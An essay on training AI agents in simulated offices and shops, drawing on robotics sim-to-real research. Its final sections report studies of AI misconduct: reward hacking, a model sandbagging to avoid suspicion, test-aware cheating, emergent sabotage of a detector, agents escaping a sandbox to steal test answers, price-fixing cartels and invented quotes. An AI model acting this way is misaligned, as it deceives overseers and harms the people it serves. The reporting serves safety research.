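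### A cafe changes its manager

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project led to AI-run shops and cafes within about a year. Andon Labs now has a shop in San Francisco, run by Claude, and a cafe in Stockholm. In both places, AI managers advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. Petersson says the shop is "not doing great" financially.

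Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the cafe first and lost 6,000 in a few months (Petersson didn't give the currency). It once agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. Andon Labs then put GPT-5.5 in charge, and after about a month the results seemed better, although the cafe had still lost money overall since opening, even before fixed costs. GPT-5.5 was harder to manipulate but could be too strict. It refused to give an influencer anything free in return for a mention to 17,000 followers, even though the mention might have been cheap advertising.

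The change of manager wasn't a controlled test. Gemini managed the cafe through its opening weeks, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand, while GPT-5.5 took over an established cafe in a different season. Andon Labs also made the change partly because of poor results, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one under any manager. A fairer test would randomly assign each week to one of the models, though a customer who had a bad experience in one model's week might then stay away during the other's.

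### Sales that nobody could record

When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the cafe's opening hours, the model analysed past sales and concluded that the current hours were the best because there had been no sales at any other time. The cafe had never opened at any other time, so its records contained no information about how many people would buy coffee an hour earlier.

Another year of records with the same opening hours wouldn't reveal the demand before opening time, because they would still show zero sales then. A policy trained to predict the cafe's sales from these records could score perfectly for those hours by forecasting no sales. The only way to learn the demand is to open early and record what sells.

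The trial can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Suppose an extra hour costs $30 in wages, and there is a 20% chance that early customers would bring in $60 a day after the cost of food and drink, leaving $30 after wages. Otherwise nobody comes, and the manager gives up after ten days. The expected gain over a year is $0.2\times\$30\times365-0.8\times\$30\times10$, or $1,950. A reward based on the year's profit would favour the trial, but one based on the first week's profit would usually penalise it.

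A simulator can let a policy practice experimenting with opening hours only if those hours affect simulated sales. CEO-Bench gives some practice at experimenting because it hides how effective each advertising channel is, so a policy has to try several to find the best.

### Continuing a real business in simulation

Andon Labs has started to combine its real businesses with simulation. It copies a business at a chosen moment, including the AI manager's messages and records, and simulates what happens next. Petersson calls this forking the environment. The real history makes models less likely to suspect they are in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

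Forking lets researchers repeat an event that happened only once. Andon Labs also runs radio stations with AI presenters, and one of them, a Gemini model, agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. The team copied the station just before the request and ran the scene 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. However, 25 refusals in a row are consistent with a model playing the song up to about 11% of the time.

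The same method could help with assigning credit. A trainer could copy the Stockholm cafe on a Monday morning, try each of two lunch prices in several copies, and compare the results for GRPO.

The song was an easy case because the result is known as soon as the model plays it or refuses. The effect of a lunch price depends on how simulated customers react after the fork. If the trainer opens a copy of the cafe an hour early, the real history has no sales from that hour to guide the simulator, so the simulator's designer or a language model has to assume how many customers arrive.

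## What robotics teaches about moving from simulation to real work

A trainer who opens a simulated cafe an hour early has to guess how many customers will come. Roboticists have faced similar unknowns for decades, because nobody can measure every surface a robot will touch. They have developed ways to train policies that still work when a guess is wrong, and to test how far a simulator can be trusted.

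### Why robots fail outside the simulator

For *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a room of 6.5 by 10 metres and loaded the scan into a simulator. They tested nine navigation policies in both the real room and the simulated one. Nearly all of the policies reached their goals almost every time in simulation, but their success varied widely in the real room.

Much of the difference came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped when its bumper touched something.

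A small error in the simulator can greatly worsen performance on real equipment, because reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that the error rewards. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers to balance a ball on a plate and a pole on a moving cart. Controllers trained in a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both simulated tasks. On the real equipment, they failed all but two trials with the ball and every trial with the pole.

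### Training in many simulators at once

Muratore and colleagues trained controllers in many slightly different simulators, and the controllers mostly worked on the real equipment without further training. This method, called domain randomization, varies a simulator's properties so that reality looks like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) had used it earlier, in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, to train a network to locate objects. They trained it only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, but it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

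To train a controller this way, the trainer chooses which properties to vary, such as weight, friction and delay, and sets a range for each. Every attempt then takes place in a simulator with randomly drawn values. If $\theta$ is the policy, $\xi$ is one setting of the simulator and $\nu$ is the distribution of settings, training maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\xi_i),$$

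the average reward over $n$ sampled simulators.

Suppose a robot's light grip succeeds 95% of the time at normal friction and 20% of the time on slippery objects, while a firm grip succeeds 80% of the time at normal friction and 75% on slippery objects. Training only at normal friction favours the light grip. If half of the simulated objects are slippery, the light grip averages 57.5% and the firm grip 77.5%, so training favours the firm grip. If the real objects are not slippery, the firm grip will succeed 15 percentage points less often than the light grip would have.

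A policy with memory can partly avoid that drawback by starting with a gentle grip and tightening it if the object slips. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that many successful policies have memory. It also explains that engineers usually calibrate the simulator first, so that the random settings cover the real conditions.

Later versions of the method adjust the settings during training. In 2019, OpenAI used one of these, automatic domain randomization, to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes the technique as training in increasingly challenging simulated environments.

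Researchers still use randomization for difficult manipulation tasks. *SimToolReal* (2026) trains a single policy for a robot hand on simulated tools built from randomly sized handles and heads, then uses it on real tools without further training. This avoids measuring the shape and physical properties of every real tool, which would be impractical.

### Measuring reality and mixing it in

System identification reduces uncertainty about how the real robot behaves, so training does not have to cover all of it. Engineers send the same commands to the real robot and the simulator, compare the movements, and adjust the simulated weights, friction and delays until the movements match. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues used this approach for a four-legged robot, fitting a model of its motors to measurements before training it to walk in simulation.

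A simulator can match every recorded movement and still be wrong about movements that nobody recorded, and a newly trained policy is likely to make some of those. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) therefore judges the simulator by what it teaches. If $\phi$ describes the ranges of the random settings, the aim is

$$\max_{\phi}\;J_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu_\phi}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right].$$

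The trainer picks the ranges over which the simulator's settings vary, trains a policy in simulation, tests it on the real robot, and uses the result to pick better ranges. Each round needs a full training run and new physical tests. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes a method that reduces the number of rounds by using earlier results to choose which ranges to try next.

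Fitting a simulator carefully brings its scores closer to real-world results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, describes a test with a two-armed robot. Scores from a simulator built with a default recipe differed from real-world scores by 17.5 points on average. A carefully built version reduced the difference to 7 points.

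Co-training adds real examples to the simulated ones during training. The trainer minimizes

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{real}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{sim}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on real data. With 50 real demonstrations and 5,000 simulated ones, random sampling would make only about 1% of the training examples real. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives each real demonstration 100 times the weight of a simulated one, though the policy may then memorize those 50. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) cites the robot Mobile ALOHA, for which co-training with existing data substantially improved performance when there were few demonstrations of the new task. However, the existing data came from real robots, so the result supports mixing data in general more than it supports simulation.

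### Does the simulator rank policies correctly?

A simulator that overstates every policy's success by 20 points can still show which policy is best. Kadian and colleagues therefore proposed judging simulators by the correlation between simulated and real scores. If policy $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $u_i$ in reality, the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i(s_i-\bar{s})(u_i-\bar{u})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(s_i-\bar{s})^2\,\sum_i(u_i-\bar{u})^2}}.$$

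A value of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates in the scanned room was only 0.18. The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination raised the correlation to 0.84. That figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the settings using the same nine policies, but stopping the robots from sliding has an obvious physical justification. A trustworthy simulator is so useful because the real tests took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

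The best combination had no random error in the movements, although real robots move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suspect their model of the errors did not match the real ones. Adding imperfections that only look realistic can therefore make a simulator less predictive.

How well simulated results predict real ones depends heavily on how closely the simulator matches the task. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between real results and scores on a general simulated benchmark, so better simulated scores tended to go with worse real ones. With a simulator built to mirror the real tasks, the correlation was 0.895.

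In recent results, the correlation between simulated and real performance depends heavily on the task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials, and less certain positive correlations for opening and closing things. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58. All nine did worse in reality, with especially large drops on tasks that require precise alignment, such as hanging mugs and inserting tubes.

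Simulated trials can also supplement real ones. Li and colleagues describe SureSim, a method that combines many simulated trials with a few pairs of matching real and simulated ones. If paired outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$ and simulated trials are unlimited, the ideal version of this method needs $1-\rho^2$ times as many real trials as real testing alone for the same precision. That is 19% as many at $\rho=0.9$ but 91% at $\rho=0.3$, so a poor simulator saves few real trials.

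### Why the winning score is too high

A policy's score in the simulators that trained it tends to overstate how well it will do elsewhere. Muratore and colleagues call this the simulation optimization bias. If $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is the average reward in $n$ sampled simulators, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right]\;\ge\;\max_\theta J(\theta).$$

The left side is the best score training can find in the sampled simulators, averaged over many possible samples. The right side is the best score any policy could get over all simulators. The left side is at least as high because training can exploit peculiarities of the sample.

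Suppose half of all offices write the day first in dates and half write the month first, and a policy always has to read 03/04 the same way. Its true accuracy is 50% with either reading. After training in one simulated office, it scores 100% on that office's dates. The better reading scores 75% on average across two training offices, 62% across ten and 54% across 100. Adding offices brings the score closer to the true accuracy but does not improve the policy. To improve, it would have to look for clues to each office's convention.

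Muratore and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for when to stop training:

1. Train a candidate policy in a random set of simulators.
2. Draw several new sets and train a rival policy in each, starting from the candidate.
3. Compare the candidate with each rival in the rival's own simulators.
4. Stop if the candidate is almost as good. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

Much of the computing goes into rival candidates that nobody will use. The test also covers only the kinds of simulator the trainer sampled, so a candidate that relied on sliding along walls would pass if all of them allowed it.

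Choosing among finished policies creates a similar bias. Li and colleagues cite a calculation in which picking the best of 27 policies, each tested 100 times, overstated the winner's success rate by 9.8 points. They also describe a benchmark in which AI agents design training for robots. When the agents could rehearse the test tasks, their own final scores came within 5 points of the official ones. On two tests with disturbances the agents had never seen, the official scores were 19 and 41 points lower.

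For office simulators, this is another reason to hold back whole companies and software packages for testing, as Mercor did.

### Varying an office's tools

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied domain randomization to models that use software tools. They collected faults from public bug reports and research papers and turned them into 22 kinds of disturbance, such as two tools having the same name or a user misspelling a word. They tested 21 models on 199 short tasks.

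Typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by roughly 40%, and temporary failures, such as a tool timing out, by roughly 30%. Larger models were not reliably more robust. A simulator that varies only the wording of requests would miss the disturbances that lowered accuracy most.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 3,905 examples with disturbed text, tool lists or descriptions. Compared with a model trained on clean examples, it recovered about 27% of the accuracy lost to misleading descriptions and about 27% of the accuracy lost to temporary failures, which its training had not included. Its accuracy on undisturbed tasks was about the same as the other model's (64.3% against 63.8%).

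The second result suggests that the model learned to keep trying, but the test rewards any retry that uses the right tool. In a real office, a payment that timed out may have gone through, in which case a second attempt would pay the supplier twice. A simulator that teaches retrying needs to check its state to count the payments made.

Varying an environment can help even if the variations are unrealistic. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the other three. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model for simulated science experiments better than a simulation of household chores did. The researchers attribute this to how much information the model had to process and how long and difficult the planning was.

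Four environments are too few to establish which features matter, so Liu and colleagues also tested one feature directly by adding small amounts of irrelevant text to what the model saw in training. This consistently improved the model's performance in other environments. A simulated inbox may therefore be more useful if it contains newsletters and old meeting invitations as well as the emails the task needs. *WebForge* (2026) applies a similar idea to generated websites by adding pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays.

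The simulated customer is another thing to vary. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), agents' success rates in the study by Seshadri and colleagues differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

### Unreliable tools and vague customers

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, in simulated service jobs. The customers could be vague, change their minds or add irrelevant details, but their underlying goal never changed. The tools could fail, or return answers that were incomplete, misleading or padded with useless text.

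Each task had 64 rollouts, all in a clean environment at first. Whenever the success rate under a type of noise came within 5 percentage points of the clean rate, the system made that noise more severe and applied it to more rollouts, up to half of the total.

The training method, a variant of GRPO, calculated advantages separately for clean and noisy rollouts. Suppose 60% of clean rollouts and 30% of noisy ones succeed. In a combined group with equal numbers of each, every success has an advantage of 1.11. With separate groups, a success has an advantage of 0.82 in the clean environment and 1.53 in the noisy one, so the policy learns more from a success in the noisy environment.

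Models trained with noise beat models trained by the same method without noise by 1.3 to 7 percentage points in noisy tests, depending on the job, and by 0.5 to 3 points in clean tests. Noise still lowered their success rates. The larger noise-trained model succeeded on 60.3% of clean retail tasks and 43.2% of noisy ones.

The way the trainers introduced the noise made a large difference. These are the smaller model's success rates on food delivery tasks:

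| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean rollouts only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise in some rollouts, fixed severity | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Noise in some rollouts, rising severity | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Training with noise in every rollout worked worse than training with none, even when the test was noisy. This was probably because the model rarely succeeded with constant noise and so had little to learn from.

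These results show that practice with simulated faults helps with simulated faults. Several of the same researchers built the noisy test, which also divides faults into customer faults and tool faults, and a language model played the customer throughout. A company could get closer to the robotics method by measuring how, and how often, its own tools fail before choosing what noise to simulate.

### Training in copies of real software

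Software is easier to copy than a physical room, and several studies have compared training in a copy with training in the original. The most detailed comparison is in *WebHarbor* (2026), for which 57 volunteers and their coding agents copied 153 real websites. The agents explored each live site and built a working copy, then people tried the tasks and reported faults for repair. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 of the agents' copies had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow functions.

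The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in 123 of the copies. They compared it with OpenWebRL, a model trained from the same starting point with the same method, but on 704 live websites.

| Test | Before training | Trained on live sites | Trained on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, 15 live sites | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, over 100 live sites | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
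| WebArena, self-hosted sites | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |

WebVoyager is the strongest evidence of transfer because the training copies included none of its sites. They did include Online-Mind2Web's sites, though not its tasks. The WebVoyager figures in the first two columns come from OpenWebRL's developers, and live sites change over time, so the models may not have faced identical tests. On WebArena, the trained model completed about six more of the 226 tasks than the untrained one.

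Training on copies of websites may have worked better because live sites block agents from much of what an office worker does. Bot detection stopped about 38% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks in the team's tests, and training on live sites rarely involves logging in or changing an account. Almost a third of the tasks on the copies require a login. On WebHarbor's own test, the lead over OpenWebRL was largest on tasks that involve logging in.

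Other studies find that copies can replace the original software for training. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) copies apps automatically. Agents trained in its copies completed about 42.3% of 149 tasks in the real apps, against 40.9% for agents trained in the real apps themselves, a difference of two tasks. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, a language model imitated a set of office programs. Training in this simulation raised an agent's success on tasks involving three programs from 27.3% to 34.5%, and the agent still did better than one trained in the actual test software.

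Awadallah and colleagues tested replicas of four websites, including GitHub and Allrecipes. A model trained on attempts in the replicas did better on the live sites than one trained only on other sites. Training on a full mixture of data, which included attempts on live websites as in co-training, worked better still. As He and colleagues found, the balance between generated and real environments still matters.

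Copies of websites are also becoming cheap to make. *WebAnything* (2026) reports an average of $2.63 in recorded model fees per site, and on five sites its copies looked more like the originals than WebHarbor's did. But a closer visual match doesn't necessarily make a copy more useful. Li and colleagues cite research on simulated robot worlds in which visual quality was only weakly to moderately related to usefulness.

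Company records can help fit the other parts of a simulated office, such as which requests arrive and how often a supplier delivers late. Trainers already fit simulated customers to real conversations, and Andon Labs starts simulations from copies of its real businesses. These methods have the same weakness as system identification, because the records cover only what the company and its customers have already done.

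### Checking simulated scores against deployed agents

The most direct test for office agents comes from Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that handles questions about card deliveries, all of which the bank had already used with customers.

The simulator was set up using 4,000 real conversations. The test then used another 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones for each version. A model judge scored each conversation on five criteria, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74. The best and worst versions were the same in both sets of scores, but the middle two swapped places.

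Four versions are too few to establish that the simulator works. If simulated and real scores were unrelated, four versions would still show a correlation of 0.74 or more about 13% of the time, and at most one pair would be ranked in the wrong order about 17% of the time. The comparison does show that the simulator's design matters. When the researchers only asked a language model to play the customer, the version that did best with real customers came last in simulation.

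The simulator ranked the versions fairly well even though its customers were unrealistic. Only 22.4% of them wrote 50 words or fewer over a whole conversation, compared with 89.0% of real customers. A simulator with talkative customers can be good enough for choosing between agents but poor for training one, because the agent would get little practice with terse customers.

The correlation also concerns a model judge's marks rather than customers' opinions, which Nubank measured in live tests. Nubank used the simulator to compare 29 configurations of a newer agent, mostly with open-weight models, in over 16,000 conversations, then chose a Qwen model and improved its instructions. In a live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

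This shows that the screening process found a good agent, but not that it rejected the right configurations, because the bank did not try the rejected ones on customers. A better test would deploy a random sample of candidates, including some that scored poorly in simulation, although customers would then have to deal with some bad agents. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

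Simulated customers have also predicted the results of marketing experiments. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) covers 67 past comparisons at a large online shop, using simulated customers that each imitated a real one. The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of cases. But most of the real effects were positive and the simulation tended to predict positive effects, which may explain part of its accuracy.

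*WebHarbor* compared four models on website tasks, using both copies of websites and the live sites. The models ranked in the same order on both, although their scores were 4 to 19 points higher on the copies. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match about 4% of the time, so this is somewhat stronger evidence than Nubank's, but the test involved no real customers.

Even two artificial tests of the same skill can rank systems differently. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites a comparison of public and hidden tests for AI agents. The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 for planning. For carrying out tasks it was −0.13, but the sample of 13 systems was too small to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

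Companies can limit the damage from a wrong prediction by releasing agents in stages. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which each new version must first pass a simulated test of business outcomes. A second check examines every decision in the same conversations, because an agent can reach the right outcome and still break a rule. A version that passes both then serves some real customers while the old version serves the rest, and the company compares the two groups' satisfaction.

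### Customers change and physics does not

In real work, customers and coworkers respond to a policy's actions, so the distribution of situations depends on the policy itself, and $\nu$ in the notation above becomes $\nu_\theta$. Friction doesn't depend on what a robot has learned. A robot's surroundings can change, and Li and colleagues mention a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials before a laboratory was rearranged and in none of 8 afterwards, but the laboratory wasn't rearranged in response to the policy.

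Suppose a shop's agent refunds every claim under $50 without checking it. This saves $2 of staff time per claim, but each fraudulent claim costs $50. In past records, 1% of claims are fraudulent, so the shop expects to gain $1.50 per claim ($2 − $0.50). Once people learn that nobody checks, the share of fraudulent claims might rise to 10%, and the shop would lose $3 per claim. A simulator fitted perfectly to the old records would still predict a gain of $1.50, because it would assume that 1% of claims are fraudulent.

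Randomizing the fraud rate helps only if the range is wide enough, and maximizing the agent's average performance is the wrong goal when fraudsters look for its weakest point. The simulator would need customers who learn from earlier attempts, as real fraudsters do. Current simulated customers are far from this, and Zhou and colleagues found them more cooperative than people.

In other respects an office is much easier to simulate than a robot. A developer can install the company's own accounting program in the simulator and get identical calculations, while nobody can copy a rubber gripper so exactly. The copy may be less faithful if the company doesn't own the software. *WebHarbor*, for example, replaces live maps and price tickers with simpler versions. Nubank's simulator uses made-up replies for tools that would change customer records, so it can't reveal faults in the bank's own systems.

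### Office work that resembles walking

Walking transferred early from simulation to reality, as Hwangbo and colleagues showed with a four-legged robot in 2019. Walking was easier to transfer because the robot's body stays the same, the robot can detect a stumble immediately and recover, and engineers can list most of the quantities they are unsure about. Handling varied objects is harder because each has its own shape, weight and surface, and small errors in contact can make the attempt fail.

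Office tasks such as entering invoices, booking rooms, resetting passwords and processing expense claims under written rules resemble walking in these ways. The software stays the same from one task to the next, mistakes usually show up in the records, and the agent can often undo them. The main unknowns, such as slow connections and missing fields, are easy to vary. Most of the good results from training in copies of websites are for tasks like these.

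Work with varied documents is more like handling objects. An agent might have to combine the customer lists of two firms that record addresses differently, or compare contracts from suppliers it has never dealt with. The software may be familiar, but every case brings details the designer did not anticipate. *SimToolReal* generates many different tools. A designer could similarly generate many different contracts and lists, then test the agent on real ones from companies that supplied no training data.

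Negotiating, selling and detecting fraud are unlike either kind of robot task because the other side adapts. A simulator can teach the routine parts and screen out bad agents, but only real customers can show how people respond to the agent over time. Often only part of a job suits simulation. When a customer asks for a refund on a broken headset, a simulator can teach the agent to update the order, much as it can teach a robot to walk, but it is less suited to teaching the agent to judge whether the headset is really broken.

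## How models exploit manufactured checks

When a simulated agent refunds a headset, the verifier can check the shop's records for the refund but can't check whether the headset was broken. Every manufactured check has gaps like this because it scores only the part of the goal that a program or judge can observe. Models tend to learn to exploit these gaps because training reinforces the highest-scoring attempts, including any that scored well for the wrong reason.

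Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment. Graders rarely work the first time, and one founder said checking them against hacking takes "many many iterations". Preventing hacking remained a top priority even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

### How a rare shortcut takes over

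Suppose a task is too hard for the policy to solve, but 1% of its attempts happen to find a shortcut that the verifier accepts. A group of 16 attempts then has a 15% chance of containing at least one that uses the shortcut. If exactly one attempt passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, the highest possible in a group of that size, and gives each failed attempt −0.26. On an easier task where eight other attempts pass legitimately, the shortcut and the legitimate solutions each get an advantage of only 0.88.

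Shortcuts are most dangerous on the hardest tasks, because if the policy never solves a task legitimately, only shortcuts are rewarded. Builders usually want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, but shortcuts alone could produce that. An expert can show that a task is solvable by solving it without seeing the answer, but someone still has to read the policy's passing attempts to find out how it passed.

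### Where exploits enter

Some exploits target the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give an example of a model that found the grading script and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. Policies trained on rubrics do something similar when they learn which criteria a judge will pass when they are only partly met.

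In other cases the grader works correctly but the simulator's rules are wrong, so a stricter grader wouldn't help. If a simulated supplier gives discounts in return for empty promises, the final bank balance really does rise, just as simulated robots did reach their goals by sliding along walls.

A model can also look for the hidden answer. Højmark and colleagues recount that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test set. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

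Finally, a model may recognize that it is in a test or simulation and behave differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a brief and, by its own account, very tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

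The security company Gray Swan tested leading models in 25 scenarios that offer a way to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap is too large to dismiss, but low rates are hard to interpret because a model could get one either by being honest or by recognizing the test.

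### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks, as MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents or prompts describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were exploitable.

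The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to have good ones. After safety training on ordinary chats, the model behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

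One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these environments. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This suggests that the other misbehaviour came largely from the model learning to do something it understood to be forbidden. Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial and cite later work in which the remedy still led to undesirable behaviour.

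The experiment does not show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose environments that allowed it. But a company that trains on thousands of cheaply generated environments may create similar conditions by accident.

### Following the grader instead of the user

A model can also pursue a high score without cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and acts on it. For example, a model might avoid faking a test result only because it expects the grader to notice. It behaves as intended, but might fake the result if it believed nobody was checking.

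In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Meinke argues that training surely never rewarded such a break-in, and that the agents arrived at it by pursuing a high score.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to help the user act alike whenever the two want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believes:

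1. They wrote fictional articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured whose preference each followed.

The method needs the parties' preferences to conflict, because in early experiments that described only one party's preference, models assumed the others shared it. The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time.

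They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
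|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The version from late in training could be very honest or very dishonest, depending on which it predicted the grader would reward. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to follow the grader also rose during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate test, a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to hack rewards shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

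These results cover a few kinds of task, and released models also receive safety training. The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but we can't tell which from one failed replication.

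### What varied training selects for

Several studies found that training in more varied environments improves transfer, and roboticists vary their simulators for the same reason. But variety may also encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

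Training in many environments can favor working out what the grader rewards over tricks that work in only one environment. As a simplified example, suppose a policy can succeed with either strategy but is initially 1,000 times as likely to use the trick. Both strategies earn the same reward, and each update multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in that environment by 1.01. After 1,000 updates in one environment, the trick is still 1,000 times as likely. If the trainer instead spreads those updates evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick's weight grows 2.7-fold over 100 updates. The general strategy's weight grows about 21,000-fold over all 1,000 updates, making it almost 8 times as likely as the trick in each environment.

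Real training is less simple, partly because a strategy that the policy rarely uses gets less reinforcement. Still, *Physics of RL*, which analyses an earlier toy model, found that enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it was very unlikely at the start. But it has to be present at the start. In simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), traits that merely correlated with good performance became more common, but a trait that appeared in none of the attempts could not spread.

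This suggests that developers should look for reward-seeking before reinforcement learning begins. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predicting how a behaviour will change during training, based on how common it is beforehand and how much the reward favours it. A related formula, fitted to one training run, predicted the reward gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

The arithmetic that favours reward-seeking also favours honest general habits, such as rereading the instructions and confirming that a change went through. The two differ in reward only where the check is wrong. Suppose an honest policy passes 60% of tasks whether the checks are sound or faulty, while a reward-seeking policy passes 60% of tasks with sound checks and 90% of tasks with faulty ones. If 5% of the checks are faulty, the reward-seeking policy averages 61.5%, and if 20% are faulty, it averages 66%.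 With no faulty checks, the two policies score the same, so training neither favours reward-seeking nor removes it.

Varied environments are still worth having, because without them a policy learns only tricks specific to its training environments. But adding environments with unreliable checks could do more harm than good. The evidence for transfer is also weaker than it looks, because most of it comes from benchmarks. Benchmarks have graders too, so a policy could score higher by getting better at predicting what graders reward, without becoming more useful to a customer.

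### Cartels and invented quotes

No instruction in Vending-Bench calls for lying or collusion. Petersson says Andon Labs began to notice serious misconduct with Claude Opus 4.6. In the version with several competing machines, agents formed price-fixing cartels. An agent also invented a lower quote from another supplier. The models sometimes justified this conduct in their written reasoning.

Claude Fable found a way to profit by making another operator dependent on a supply chain that Fable controlled, which may not have been legal. It also considered refusing a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and so could not be harmed.

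All of this raises the final balance. A cartel or a false quote can also raise profits in a real market, so a company that judges its agent only by profit should expect the agent to find such strategies.

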